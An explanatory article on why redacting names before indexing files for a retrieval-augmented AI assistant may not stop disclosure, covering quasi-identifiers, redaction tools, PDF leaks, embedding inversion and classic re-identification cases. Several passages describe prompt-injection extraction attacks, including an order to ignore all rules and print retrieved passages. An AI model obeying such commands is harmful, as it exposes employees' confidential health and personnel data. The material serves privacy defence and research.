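# Redacting documents before AI indexing: why it may not prevent disclosure of sensitive information

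## What happens when documents are indexed, and what counts as disclosure

Redaction is the removal of chosen words from a document, usually to protect the people it describes. Many organisations now redact their files because an AI assistant is about to index them. The assistant is a language model that answers employees' questions using relevant text that software finds in the organisation's files. Those files may include health notes, disciplinary letters and plans that only a few managers should see. Before indexing, a program deletes names, phone numbers and staff numbers or replaces them with placeholders, and the organisation expects this to keep people's secrets safe.

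An invented company with 12,000 staff replaces names with the placeholder [PERSON]. Passage A, from an occupational-health note, reads "[PERSON], a team leader at the cold-store site, returns after the spring launch". The note also gives the reason for the absence, treatment for alcohol dependence. According to passage B, from the minutes of a project meeting, the deputy runs the labelling project until the spring launch. Passage C, from an unredacted newsletter, contains the name of the head of the labelling project.

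### From files to index

Most assistants of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software fetches stored passages that match a question and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. Researchers at Facebook introduced the method in 2020. A model on its own can use only its training data, which stops at some date, but RAG also lets it use newer documents, such as last week's meeting minutes.

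*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software prepares documents for indexing by cutting them into passages, called chunks. Long passages scatter the model's attention and short ones break up the meaning, so the length is a compromise. The length also matters for privacy. If the health note had been cut in the middle, the job and the site would be in one passage and the diagnosis in another.

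An embedding model then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The index consists of the passages, their embeddings and metadata such as file names and dates. Embeddings do not hide the text well. Mu and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct the original words from an embedding. The index also normally keeps the passages in plain text, because the language model needs words to work from.

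When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers and the software compares them with those of the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q and d are the two lists of numbers. It reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The software shortlists the passages with the highest scores, a second model may re-rank the shortlist more carefully, and the best k passages go to the language model. Taking the name out of passage A does little to this arithmetic. The job, the site and the illness are all still there, so the passage should score well against a question about sick leave in the cold store.

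Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the last step as y = G(q, D_q), where G is the language model, q the question, D_q the set of retrieved passages and y the answer. G also draws on facts it learned in training, and redacting the company's files does not remove those.

### One search or many

The simplest systems do all this once per question. *SoK*, a review of retrieval by AI agents (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), points out that when an answer depends on several documents that do not resemble one another, a single search misses the ones that connect them. Suppose a user asks the company's assistant when the cold-store team leader comes back. Passage A is a close match, but passage C is about the labelling project, so it scores low and probably never reaches the model.

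An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, search among them. In the formal account that Mishra and colleagues give, the agent has a working memory M that at the start holds only the user's question. At each step the model picks an action: search, reason, use some other tool, or stop. If it searches, the results o join the memory,

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ o_t,

and the next query can draw on them. An agent that has fetched passage A can therefore search for "spring launch", a phrase the user never typed. Some newer designs go further. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrieval for such agents, mentions one that lets the agent run shell commands over the whole collection, in which case the limit of k passages no longer caps how much the model reads.

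### Details that point to a person

A direct identifier, such as a full name or staff number, picks out one person on its own, though whether it does can depend on the setting. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a surname such as Smith, which may be enough to distinguish someone at work but not in the general population.

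A quasi-identifier is a detail that fits many people but can identify one person when combined with other details. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) gives gender, job, postcode and age as examples. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a hypothetical record of a pregnant, unemployed veteran, who would be much easier to find in Baltimore County than in the whole of North America. Passage A has at least three quasi-identifiers: the job, the site and the period of absence. How much the placeholder hides depends on how many of the 12,000 staff fit all of them.

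Auxiliary information is whatever the person asking already knows or can find outside the redacted documents. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of a hospital list with names, medical numbers, rooms, times and test results. Even if the names and numbers are deleted, someone with a second list of rooms, times and names can work out whose results are whose. Because the hospital cannot know whether such a list exists, they advise against using the word "anonymisation" at all. In a workplace, the auxiliary information may exist only in someone's memory, such as a colleague's recollection of which team leaders were away before the launch.

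### Four kinds of disclosure

Identity disclosure happens when a reader works out whom a text is about, which does not require a name. The European Data Protection Board's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, considers a person identifiable if someone can, by means reasonably likely to be used, tell that person apart from others in a way that allows different treatment. For example, a manager who decides to pass over whichever cold-store team leader is on leave has used passage A against an identifiable person.

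Attribute disclosure happens when a reader learns a new, confidential fact about a person. It often follows from identity disclosure, but Domingo-Ferrer shows that either can occur without the other. If the company had three cold-store team leaders on leave, and all three notes mentioned treatment for alcohol dependence, a reader who could not match notes to people would still know each person's diagnosis. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) ranks attribute disclosure as the most serious kind, on the grounds that learning whose record it is harms privacy only if it leads to a confidential fact. This fits passage A well enough, since the harm there comes from the diagnosis.

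Neither kind of disclosure requires certainty. Garfinkel and colleagues count a data release as a disclosure if it moves someone's estimate from 50% to 90%, even though that person is still uncertain and may be wrong. In an example from the ICO, a stranger sees that a house sold for £500,000 and infers that the owner earns about £100,000. The inferred income is personal data about the owner whether or not it is correct. Wrong inferences can also cause harm, as when a colleague attributes the health note to the wrong team leader.

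Membership disclosure reveals that a particular document or record is in the collection. Researchers first studied it for models' training data, and Arzanipour and colleagues define it for RAG using a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the index. The attacker sends the system a question, sees the answer and the document, and guesses whether the document was in the index. The index protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. A document's existence can itself be sensitive. For example, someone who learns that a company holds an alcohol-treatment note on a particular employee gains little more by reading it.

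Domingo-Ferrer is sceptical about membership attacks on trained models because training data usually covers only a sample of people. A record that matches someone's details may belong to somebody else, so the person can plausibly deny being in the set. I would not apply this argument to a company's index, which may hold all of its occupational-health notes. Many assistants also list the documents behind an answer, so users can learn that a document exists without mounting an attack.

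Some secrets, such as a planned merger, a site closure or the date of a spring launch, concern no individual. The first step in the EDPB's test for anonymous data is to determine whether the information relates to a natural person. A merger plan may not, in which case it is legally anonymous even though it is among the company's most sensitive information. Redacting names is not meant to protect such secrets. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) describes the goal of text anonymisation as preventing identity disclosure by masking personal identifiers and leaving the rest of the document unchanged.

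### Who is asking

Whether an answer discloses anything also depends on who reads it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, counts it as a violation when accurate data goes to the wrong recipient or is used for the wrong purpose. The company's occupational-health nurse is allowed to read passage A with the name in it, but four other readers are more worrying.

A curious colleague has the most auxiliary information, such as knowledge of faces, shifts and holidays. The ICO and Garfinkel et al. both warn data holders to account for this kind of knowledge. Arzanipour et al. would class this person as an "aware observer", someone who sees only the assistant's answers but already knows some of the information behind them.

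An outsider with an account, such as a contractor or a thief with a stolen password, knows less and may try harder. Arzanipour and colleagues describe the usual method. The attacker asks a question on the target topic, to steer the search towards the right passages, and adds a command telling the model to repeat those passages word for word. The attacker then does the same with another topic.

An innocent question can also lead to disclosure. Arzanipour and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that is asked about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient in its reply. At the company, a shift planner might ask who is covering for whom until the launch and receive the health note as background.

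The company that hosts the language model also receives the questions and the retrieved passages, unless the organisation runs the model on its own machines. Redaction limits what the host's staff can see, but it does less to change the legal position. Under the EDPB draft, a firm that processes data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from that other party's perspective. If the 12,000-person company can still tell whom passage A is about, for instance because it keeps the original note, the passage is personal data for the host too. A research institute that received the same text for its own independent study would judge it by what the institute itself could find out.

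### What researchers have tested

Research on privacy in RAG is recent. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on it, found in a July 2025 search. Three date from 2023 and 51 from 2024. Attacks are the main subject of 56% and defences of 36%. The review identifies five places where information can leak: the stored documents, the database of embeddings, the retrieved passages, the answer, and users' questions, which may contain secrets and end up in a log.

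These papers discuss anonymising stored documents, a group of defences that includes redaction, more than any other defence against leakage, but testing lags behind. Bodea and colleagues scored each defence's maturity from 0 to 1 by averaging the shares of papers that published code, used more than one dataset and discussed running costs. Document anonymisation scored 0.23. They found no work on how it might support access control (rules on which user may retrieve which documents) and no experiment that applied several defences in sequence. They also found little on agents, which is the larger gap now that agents do so much of the searching.

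*Agents That Know Too Much* distinguishes inference, where a single answer lets someone deduce a hidden fact, from composition, where the fact emerges only from two or more answers together. This distinction is why agents matter. A redaction program typically works through one document at a time, and by that standard it succeeded at the company. Passage A contains no name, passage B contains neither a name nor any mention of health, and passage C is ordinary staff news. That leaves open whether the team leader's treatment stays secret once an assistant can fetch all three, search again using what it found, and show the results to someone who already knows a few things about the cold store.

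## Removing identifiers: methods, error rates and where in the pipeline to do it

Redaction software has to find the words that identify someone and then remove or replace them. Researchers use two rates to measure how well a tool finds identifiers. Recall is the share of the real identifiers that the tool finds, and when it is low, names stay in the index. Precision is the share of the tool's finds that really are identifiers, and when it is low, the tool removes ordinary words and the assistant's answers get worse. Many of the detailed measurements come from hospital notes, because researchers can count errors against a fixed list of the 18 kinds of identifier that US health-privacy rules require hospitals to remove before sharing records. Minutes, emails and disciplinary letters differ from nursing notes, so hospital figures are only a rough guide for the company with 12,000 staff.

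### Finding the identifiers

Pattern rules are the traditional method. A rule describes the format of an identifier, such as an email address or a staff number with a fixed number of digits, and a program flags any text that matches. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same nursing notes, and rules alone found 25.7% of the identifiers, at 87.1% precision. Most names have no fixed format for a rule to describe. Rules also transfer poorly between countries. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule that fits US phone numbers does not fit British ones.

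Trained taggers learn to label words from context, using a large set of texts in which people have marked the names, places and dates. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used free framework, runs taggers alongside pattern rules and merges their finds, so its results depend on the components a company plugs in. Burkin used it to run a tagger trained on hospital notes, which found 87.0% of the identifiers at 58.3% precision (the share of flagged items that were identifiers). Switching on Presidio's general-purpose tagger and two more of its built-in detectors raised the share of identifiers found by about two points but cut precision to about 5%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness on children's cancer notes, where a general-purpose tagger labelled drugs, diagnoses and parts of the body as identifiers.

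Language models now do better than either. Burkin ran Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on a single workstation, so no text left the machine. The software gives the model a note in pieces of 2,000 characters, along with forty invented notes and their correct answers, and the model returns a list of identifying words. Ordinary code then finds those words in the note and replaces them, ignoring any that the model made up, so the model cannot reword the note. This found 95.6% of the identifiers at 87.6% precision. Adding the hospital tagger raised recall to 98.7%, mainly because the tagger caught 19 of the 23 place names that the language model had missed, but precision dropped to 57.1%. When the model was asked to double-check its own list, it removed about a quarter of the real identifiers.

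For the final comparison Burkin used notes set aside from development: nursing notes with 889 identifiers, and discharge summaries with 29,023.

| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, hospital tagger and rules | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |
| Language model and rules | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| Stanford/Penn hospital tagger | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
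| Philter, an older rule-based tool | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |

The comparison favours Burkin's own combinations because they were tuned on similar nursing notes, while the other tools ran as published. The discharge summaries are also partly artificial, because the hospital had already blanked out the identifiers and Burkin filled the blanks with invented ones. Still, the ranking changes so much between the columns that a company could not pick a tool from either column alone. The scoring also counts any overlap as a find, so a tool that removes a first name but leaves the surname beside it can get full credit.

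### Insiders' words and other hospitals' notes

Some identifiers are hard to recognize without local knowledge. In the notes that Palacios and colleagues studied, "TCH" stands for Texas Children's Hospital and "Mark Wallace Tower" is one of its buildings. They tested eight language models on 100 notes in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them with a prompt that listed the 18 legal categories. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local terms, mostly abbreviations for the hospital. When the researchers added four local categories to the prompt, including hospital abbreviations and building names, those 61 misses fell to 13. They chose the categories by studying errors on the same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on new notes.

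The annotators had also overlooked such terms. The language models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and when an expert checked 49 of them, all 49 were genuine. Palacios and colleagues re-marked the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers. Recall on those notes with the original prompt fell from 97% to 85%, though the model's output was no worse than before. Because these were the worst cases, 85% is not an estimate for the whole set. But any published recall is measured only against the identifiers annotators noticed, so it can mislead buyers about how many identifiers a tool misses.

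"Cold-store site" in passage A is an identifier of this kind. Everyone at the company knows where it is, but a general tool has no basis for flagging it. Unlike a software vendor, the company can list its own site nicknames, project names and abbreviations in the prompt. It can also give the tool its staff directory to match all 12,000 names directly.

Tools tuned in one place often do worse in another. In *TIDE 2.0*, Posada, Datta and Desai (2026) trained a tagger on notes from Stanford's hospitals. It found 88% of the identifiers in other Stanford notes but 77% of those in a second institution's notes. The share of hospital names it found fell from 79% to 39%, and the share of phone numbers from 85% to 56%. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, which counted an identifier as found only if the tagger covered at least 80% of it and labelled it correctly. Ignoring labels, the tagger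 covered 95% of the identifying characters in the second institution's notes. Strict scoring is less likely to explain a result Burkin cites, in which a tagger trained on one set of hospital notes found 39% of the names in another hospital's notes, while tools built on word lists found 97%.

Larger models have trouble with places too. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on the Stanford notes, and none found more than 66% of the locations. The overall averages understate this weakness for a company whose site names narrow a search to a few dozen people. Burkin advises measuring any tool's recall on a sample of one's own documents.

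### What goes in the gap

After finding a name, the tool can delete it. Deletion leaves the least information behind, but a sentence with two deleted names no longer shows who did what to whom. The company instead replaces each name with a label such as [PERSON], which at least shows where a person was mentioned.

A tool can also replace real names with invented ones. The main argument for this is that readers cannot easily tell any real names the tool missed from the fakes. Posada, Datta and Desai mention evidence for this from other systems but did not test it on their own system. The drawback in an assistant is that a user who asks who is on leave gets a confident answer naming a person who does not exist or, worse, a real colleague who happens to share the invented name.

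A consistent pseudonym replaces a person's name with the same substitute wherever that person appears. TIDE 2.0 combines a secret key with the original name to pick a substitute from a fixed list, so the same name always gets the same substitute and nobody has to store a table matching the two. It encrypts record numbers into other numbers of the same length. It also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same offset, between 3 and 180 days, which preserves the intervals between them. Shifting dates this way suits hospital notes, because each note belongs to one patient. Meeting minutes can mention several people and don't belong to any one of them, so it is unclear whose offset they should get.

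Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym keeps the index useful. If the cold-store team leader is PERSON_17 in every document, the assistant can answer "what training has PERSON_17 completed?" or follow a grievance from the first email to the final letter. It cannot do either if every name is replaced with [PERSON]. But the pseudonym also links the team leader's health note, shift rotas, training records and project minutes, so a single search for PERSON_17 retrieves them all. A reader who identifies the team leader from any one of these documents, even a shift rota, then knows who the rest are about.

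The company could partly solve this by using one key for health notes and another for project files, because each key gives a name a different substitute. The assistant could then follow a person within each collection but not from one to the other, at least not by pseudonym. It would also be unable to answer legitimate questions that need both collections.

The key itself has to be kept secret, because anyone who has it can run the staff directory through the same procedure and identify the people behind the substitutes. Two people may also end up with the same substitute. In tests by Posada, Datta and Desai, this happened to 0.4% of names in a set of 2,000 and 3.3% in a set of 20,000. Such errors add a little noise to a research database, but in a company's personnel files they could attach one employee's warning letter to another employee.

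They checked that the substitutes were consistent and that a new key changed them all, but they did not run an attack to link records back to people.

### Twenty mentions of one person

A recall of 99% sounds close to complete. It describes single mentions, though, and a company's files mention most people many times. Suppose that a tool catches each mention with probability 0.99, that the files mention a person 20 times, and that the tool's errors are independent. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The chance that at least one survives is

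1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Across 12,000 staff that makes about 2,200 people with at least one surviving mention.

| Share of mentions caught | Chance that at least one of 20 survives | Staff affected, of 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 92% | about 11,100 |
| 96.5% | 51% | about 6,100 |
| 99% | 18% | about 2,200 |
| 99.9% | 2% | about 240 |

The independence assumption is not realistic. A tool that misses a surname because it is also an ordinary word, such as May, will probably miss it again in the next document. If the tool caught either every mention of a person or none, 99% recall would leave about 120 people exposed, each in all 20 places. The true number for the company probably lies between 120 and 2,200. Even 120 is a concern, and if errors were independent, getting down to that number would take a recall of about 99.95%, higher than any tool in Burkin's comparison reached on any set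 of notes.

Most names that a tool misses do little damage. A name left in a canteen notice reveals almost nothing, but one left in the occupational-health note identifies the person it describes. The harm also depends on how the tool replaced the names it did find. If it used the label [PERSON], a missed name exposes the passage that contains it. If it used consistent pseudonyms, a letter that opens with PERSON_17 and gives the team leader's real first name in its third paragraph exposes that letter and every other document that mentions PERSON_17. Consistent pseudonyms help search the most, but they also make each missed name more harmful.

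### Before the index, after the search, or in the answer

By redacting documents before indexing them, the company protects the stored copies, including from thieves and any outside firm that hosts the index. But it must decide once, for every reader and every question, what to remove. The occupational-health nurse sees the same [PERSON] placeholder as a curious colleague, and nobody can search by name.

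Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, try to reduce the damage to search by masking less. Their system, TRIP-RAG, scores each name, place or other specific term in a document on three things: how much masking it lowers the privacy risk of the whole text, how far masking it moves the text's embedding, and how close the term's embedding is to the document's. The system replaces high-risk terms of low usefulness with vaguer descriptions and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhu and colleagues report protection comparable to masking everything. The share of relevant passages that a search returned fell by less than 35% from its level on the original text, and answers were up to 56% better than with earlier methods.

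Their attacker, however, tries to recover a masked term from the text around it, which is a narrower threat than a colleague who knows the cold store. The scoring could even work against the team leader, because the terms that help a search most, such as the site and the job, also help a colleague identify that person. Whether TRIP-RAG kept those terms would depend on the weight it gave to risk.

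Another option is to keep the original text in the index and redact the passages after the search, before the answering model receives them. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) presents a system that does this. The system's owner writes rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients", and the software attaches each rule to the passages it most resembles. A language model then applies the rules to the retrieved passages by cutting out the sensitive words or rephrasing. The prompt for this step does not contain the user's question, so a user cannot insert a command to skip the redaction.

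Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with telling the answering model what to withhold. They used 20 invented articles and two small open models, and scored privacy as the share of relevant rules that an answer followed. Instructions alone scored 0.50, falling to 0.20 when the question included an order to ignore all rules and print the passages. Cutting out the words beforehand scored 0.83, and 0.78 under the same attack, while rephrasing did somewhat worse. Cutting also reduced how much of the harmless information the answers contained, from 0.69 to 0.60, and required at least one extra run of a language model per question.

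The search still runs on the original words, which leaves a gap that Al Masoud and colleagues describe but did not test. In a police archive that hides the names of minor offenders, someone who knows there is only one John Doe could ask what offence John Doe committed and be told that a man did not pay for his parking spot. The reply omits the name, but the search used the name in the question to find the record. At the company, a colleague could type the team leader's real name and receive a redacted summary of the health note. Redaction before indexing blocks this route because the name is no longer there to match.

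Identifiers can be removed as late as the finished answer. The language model works from the original passages, and a tool then redacts its output. By then, whoever hosts the model has received the unredacted passages.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared redacting documents before indexing with redacting the answer. They tested six methods on 800 documents: 300 BBC news articles, 300 emails from the energy company Enron and 200 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Three methods used Presidio to find identifiers, then either deleted them, replaced them with labels or had a language model invent substitutes. The other three added random noise to the wording to satisfy versions of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an output can reveal.

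For every version of every document, the assistant wrote a summary and also answered a request to list the private information in the text. GPT-4o mini, the language model that wrote these answers, also compared each list with the original document and gave a leakage score from 0 to 100. Bodea and colleagues judged the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its word sequence a summary shares with the one that the assistant wrote from the original document. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The results for the three Presidio methods were as follows.

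| Documents | Method | Leakage: redacted before indexing / in the answer | Summary match: redacted before indexing / in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC news | Deletion | 8 / 23 | 0.47 / 0.93 |
| BBC news | Labels | 36 / 29 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| BBC news | Invented substitutes | 14 / 11 | 0.38 / 0.61 |
| Enron emails | Deletion | 31 / 38 | 0.33 / 0.95 |
| Enron emails | Labels | 48 / 43 | 0.33 / 0.92 |
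| Enron emails | Invented substitutes | 30 / 18 | 0.26 / 0.62 |
| Court judgments | Deletion | 40 / 57 | 0.50 / 0.96 |
| Court judgments | Labels | 59 / 67 | 0.51 / 0.94 |
| Court judgments | Invented substitutes | 34 / 26 | 0.50 / 0.74 |

Bodea and colleagues conclude that redacting the answer keeps summaries more useful than early redaction does but protects privacy less. The table supports the privacy finding for deletion, where early redaction led to less leakage in all three collections. With invented substitutes, early redaction led to more leakage. The summary scores are also biased toward late redaction, because removing a few names from a finished summary leaves it close to the unredacted version it is compared with, whereas early redaction makes the model write a new summary from a changed text.

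Deletion and labelling both start from Presidio's finds, so they should remove the same words, yet on the BBC articles deletion had a leakage score of 8 and labelling 36. The scoring may be the cause, since the grading prompt had the model count placeholders as private details. The gap is probably weak evidence of which method protects people better.

A bigger limit for this company's question is that a filter restricted each search to one chosen document, from which the assistant received at most two passages. It could not find a second document and combine the two. The leakage score also counted surviving names, contact details, dates, places and other identifying details. Passage A would probably do well by that measure, even though it still contains the diagnosis, the job and the absence. The case study is good evidence on how many identifiers get through and how removing them affects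 summaries, but it did not test whether information from different documents could be combined.

### Copies that keep the original words

Redacting a document does little if another copy of the words is still accessible. PDFs are the best-documented case. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 redaction tools and found that two of them only drew a black box over the text, which could still be copied from the file. This is worse for an index than for a human reader, because software that extracts text from a PDF usually takes the stored characters even where a box covers them, so the hidden name would end up in an indexed passage.

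The other tools removed the text but left a gap of the same width. In most fonts letters differ in width, so the gap rules out every name that does not fit. In Times New Roman, for instance, "martian" and "mineral" would fit the same gap but "cat" would not. Microsoft Word adds a further clue when it saves a PDF, because it shifts letters slightly along the line to correct rounding errors, and the shifts after a name depend on the letters in it. Bland and colleagues calculated that a typical Word PDF leaks about 13 bits of information on a redacted surname. That is enough to halve a list of candidates 13 times, which would reduce a staff directory of 12,000 names to one or two.

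Text extraction normally discards the spacing, so the index does not contain it. The spacing matters when the assistant links to the redacted PDF as its source. Removing the name in Word before saving the PDF avoids the problem, and turning pages into images reduces it. Some of the tools may have changed since 2022, but older PDFs in an archive will still have the spacing they were saved with.

File names, comments, tracked changes and metadata such as the author field are easier to overlook than the main text because people may not think of them as part of the document. If a health note has a surname in its file name, the surname stays in the index after the tool has cleaned the text, and an assistant that lists its sources will display it. Some assistants also cache answers to reuse when a question is repeated, and an answer cached before the redaction can still contain the name. Logs may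 hold users' questions and the passages that the system sent to the model.

Embeddings need the same care. If the company indexed its documents before redacting them, each old embedding is a list of numbers that still represents the original wording. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes six methods for rebuilding text from embeddings. The earliest, from 2023, needed a large leaked collection of texts paired with their embeddings. Two of the newer ones need only the embedding and the ability to run text through the same embedding model. The attacker guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the guess. The one method for attackers without access to the embedding model still needs some leaked pairs, and its reconstructions matched only a modest part of the original wording.

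An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a system uses may be able to find out. Raelijohn and colleagues showed that, when the document collection is public, an outsider can often identify the model from the documents returned for a few odd queries. This would not work directly on the company's private files, but a contractor with an account may well know the model anyway. The remedy is simple and inexpensive, and consists of deleting the old index and its backups, then embedding the redacted text again.

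### Private matter without a fixed edge

The methods discussed so far detect identifiers, which have a beginning and an end. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that private information in ordinary writing has no such boundary, so nobody can specify exactly what a tool should look for. They were writing about text for training language models, but the argument applies equally to an index.

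Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's, which reveal the divorce, and deleting their whole conversation still leaves the one between Bob and Charlie, which Alice took no part in. Bob's question about custody never mentions divorce, and is private only because a reader can infer the divorce from it. A tool would need a rule for which messages count as part of the secret, and the researchers doubt that such a rule exists. For example, it would have to decide whether a later message that describes Alice as single counts. They add that a text may be sensitive because of facts it doesn't contain, and that removing some words can change how sensitive the others are.

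Part of this argument is out of date. In 2022 the available software was mostly taggers, but a current language model can easily recognize that a question about custody suggests a separation. The point about missing context has held up better. Passage B, the minutes that mention the deputy, contains nothing private, and no human or machine could know that it matters without having seen the health note.

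Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026), in *RedacBench*, measured how well language models remove information when given a policy instead of a list of identifiers. They collected 514 texts by students, Enron staff and US government officials, wrote 187 policies, and broke the texts down into 8,053 separate facts. Security is the share of sensitive facts that a reader can no longer infer, and utility is the share of harmless facts that survive. Masking words reached a limit that larger models did not raise. Rewriting did better, especially when a model repeatedly checked the text for remaining policy violations and rewrote it. The best of the 11 models reached 80.9% security, but only 37.6% utility. Newer models have probably improved on both figures, but increasing security reduced utility with every model tested, and each test again dealt with a single text.

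Brown and colleagues consider redaction tools suitable for private details that have a fixed form and mean the same thing in any context, such as phone numbers. A company has many such details, and there is little reason to keep staff numbers, home addresses or bank details in an index that everyone can search. Posada, Datta and Desai note that documented attacks on health data have mostly started from identifiers that a tool missed, so raising recall from 88% to 99% removes most of the easiest starting points for an attack.

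Removing identifiers probably helps most against accidental disclosure. If a shift planner's question happens to bring up the health note, the planner reads that a team leader at the cold store is being treated for alcohol dependence, but a planner who has never worked with the cold store does not learn who it is.

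## Checking how many people the remaining details fit

The placeholder in passage A hides the team leader only if enough other staff fit the job, the site and the absence. To check this, the company can list the details left in the passage, count how many of its staff share all of them, and flag the passage if the number is small.

### From 12,000 people to one

Each detail shortens the list of candidates.

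| Detail | Staff who still fit | Bits supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works for the company | 12,000 | |
| At the cold-store site | 600 | 4.32 |
| Team leader | 60 | 3.32 |
| Away until the spring launch | 3 | 4.32 |
| Heads the labelling project | 1 | 1.58 |

A reader who knows the site's team leaders can narrow the candidates to three from passage A alone. Passage B adds the last detail, that a deputy runs the labelling project until the launch. Only one person fits all four details, even though most of them are ordinary and hundreds of people work at the site, 60 of them as team leaders.

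Each bit halves the list, so picking one person out of 12,000 takes log₂ 12,000 ≈ 13.55 bits, and a detail that cuts the list from a people to b people supplies log₂(a/b) bits. Apart from rounding, the four details add up to the 13.55 bits needed. Passage A alone falls log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits short because it leaves three people on the list. Bits also allow comparison between different kinds of clues. In passage A, the absence narrows the list more than the job title does, though the job title may look like the most personal detail.

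The bits add up because each row counts only people who also fit the rows above it. Multiplying each detail's share of the whole workforce gives the wrong count when details are correlated. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) includes an example table of 12 patients, of whom six are white and five are women. Multiplying the shares predicts 12 × 6/12 × 5/12 = 2.5 white women, but the table has one.

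The estimate can also be too small. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model estimating how many people shared a set of details that included autism and social anxiety. The model used a 10% rate for social anxiety, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%, so its estimate was five times too small. For a privacy check, an estimate that is too large is worse because it makes a risky passage look safe.

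### Birth dates, searches, films and journeys

Sweeney had already used such a combination to identify a patient. A database of insurance claims by 135,000 Massachusetts patients left out names but included each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. For $20 she bought the voter list for Cambridge, which had the same three details alongside names and addresses. By matching the two, she found the record of the state's governor, as El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) recount in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*.

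In her 2000 paper, she estimated how many other Americans the same three details could identify. For each ZIP code and age band in the 1990 census, she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. Ages 19 to 24, for example, allow 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had more residents of that age than combinations, she counted none of them as likely to be unique. Otherwise she counted all of them. By this method, 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people, were likely to be unique. The figure fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county.

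The rule is coarse, because people can share a birthday long before every birthday is taken. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, estimated the overlaps. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in one area, and birthdays fall evenly over the year, the expected number who share theirs with nobody else in the group is

n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹.

For n = 365, this is about 37% of the group, whereas Sweeney's rule would count everyone in a group that size as unique. Golle found that 63% of Americans were unique in the 2000 census and 61% in the 1990 census. He could not explain the gap between his 61% and Sweeney's 87% because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected that coarse age data in the 1990 census contributed. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains part of the gap.

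Golle also measured how quickly the risk falls when the details become less exact.

| Known along with sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

People whose details are not unique may still share them with only a few others. Grouping the population by county and full birth date put 43.6% of people in groups of five or fewer.

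Records of ordinary activity can identify people, just as demographic details can. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the web searches of about 657,000 users, replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym. New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches, which included her town and her own name. The pseudonym made this easier because it linked all her searches, as PERSON_17 would link the team leader's documents.

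The same year, Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. They picked records at random and gave a matching program a few ratings and dates from each, with errors added. The program scored every record, giving more weight to films that few people had rated, and reported a match only if the best score was well ahead of the second best. Given eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, and dates that could be off by two weeks, it singled out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

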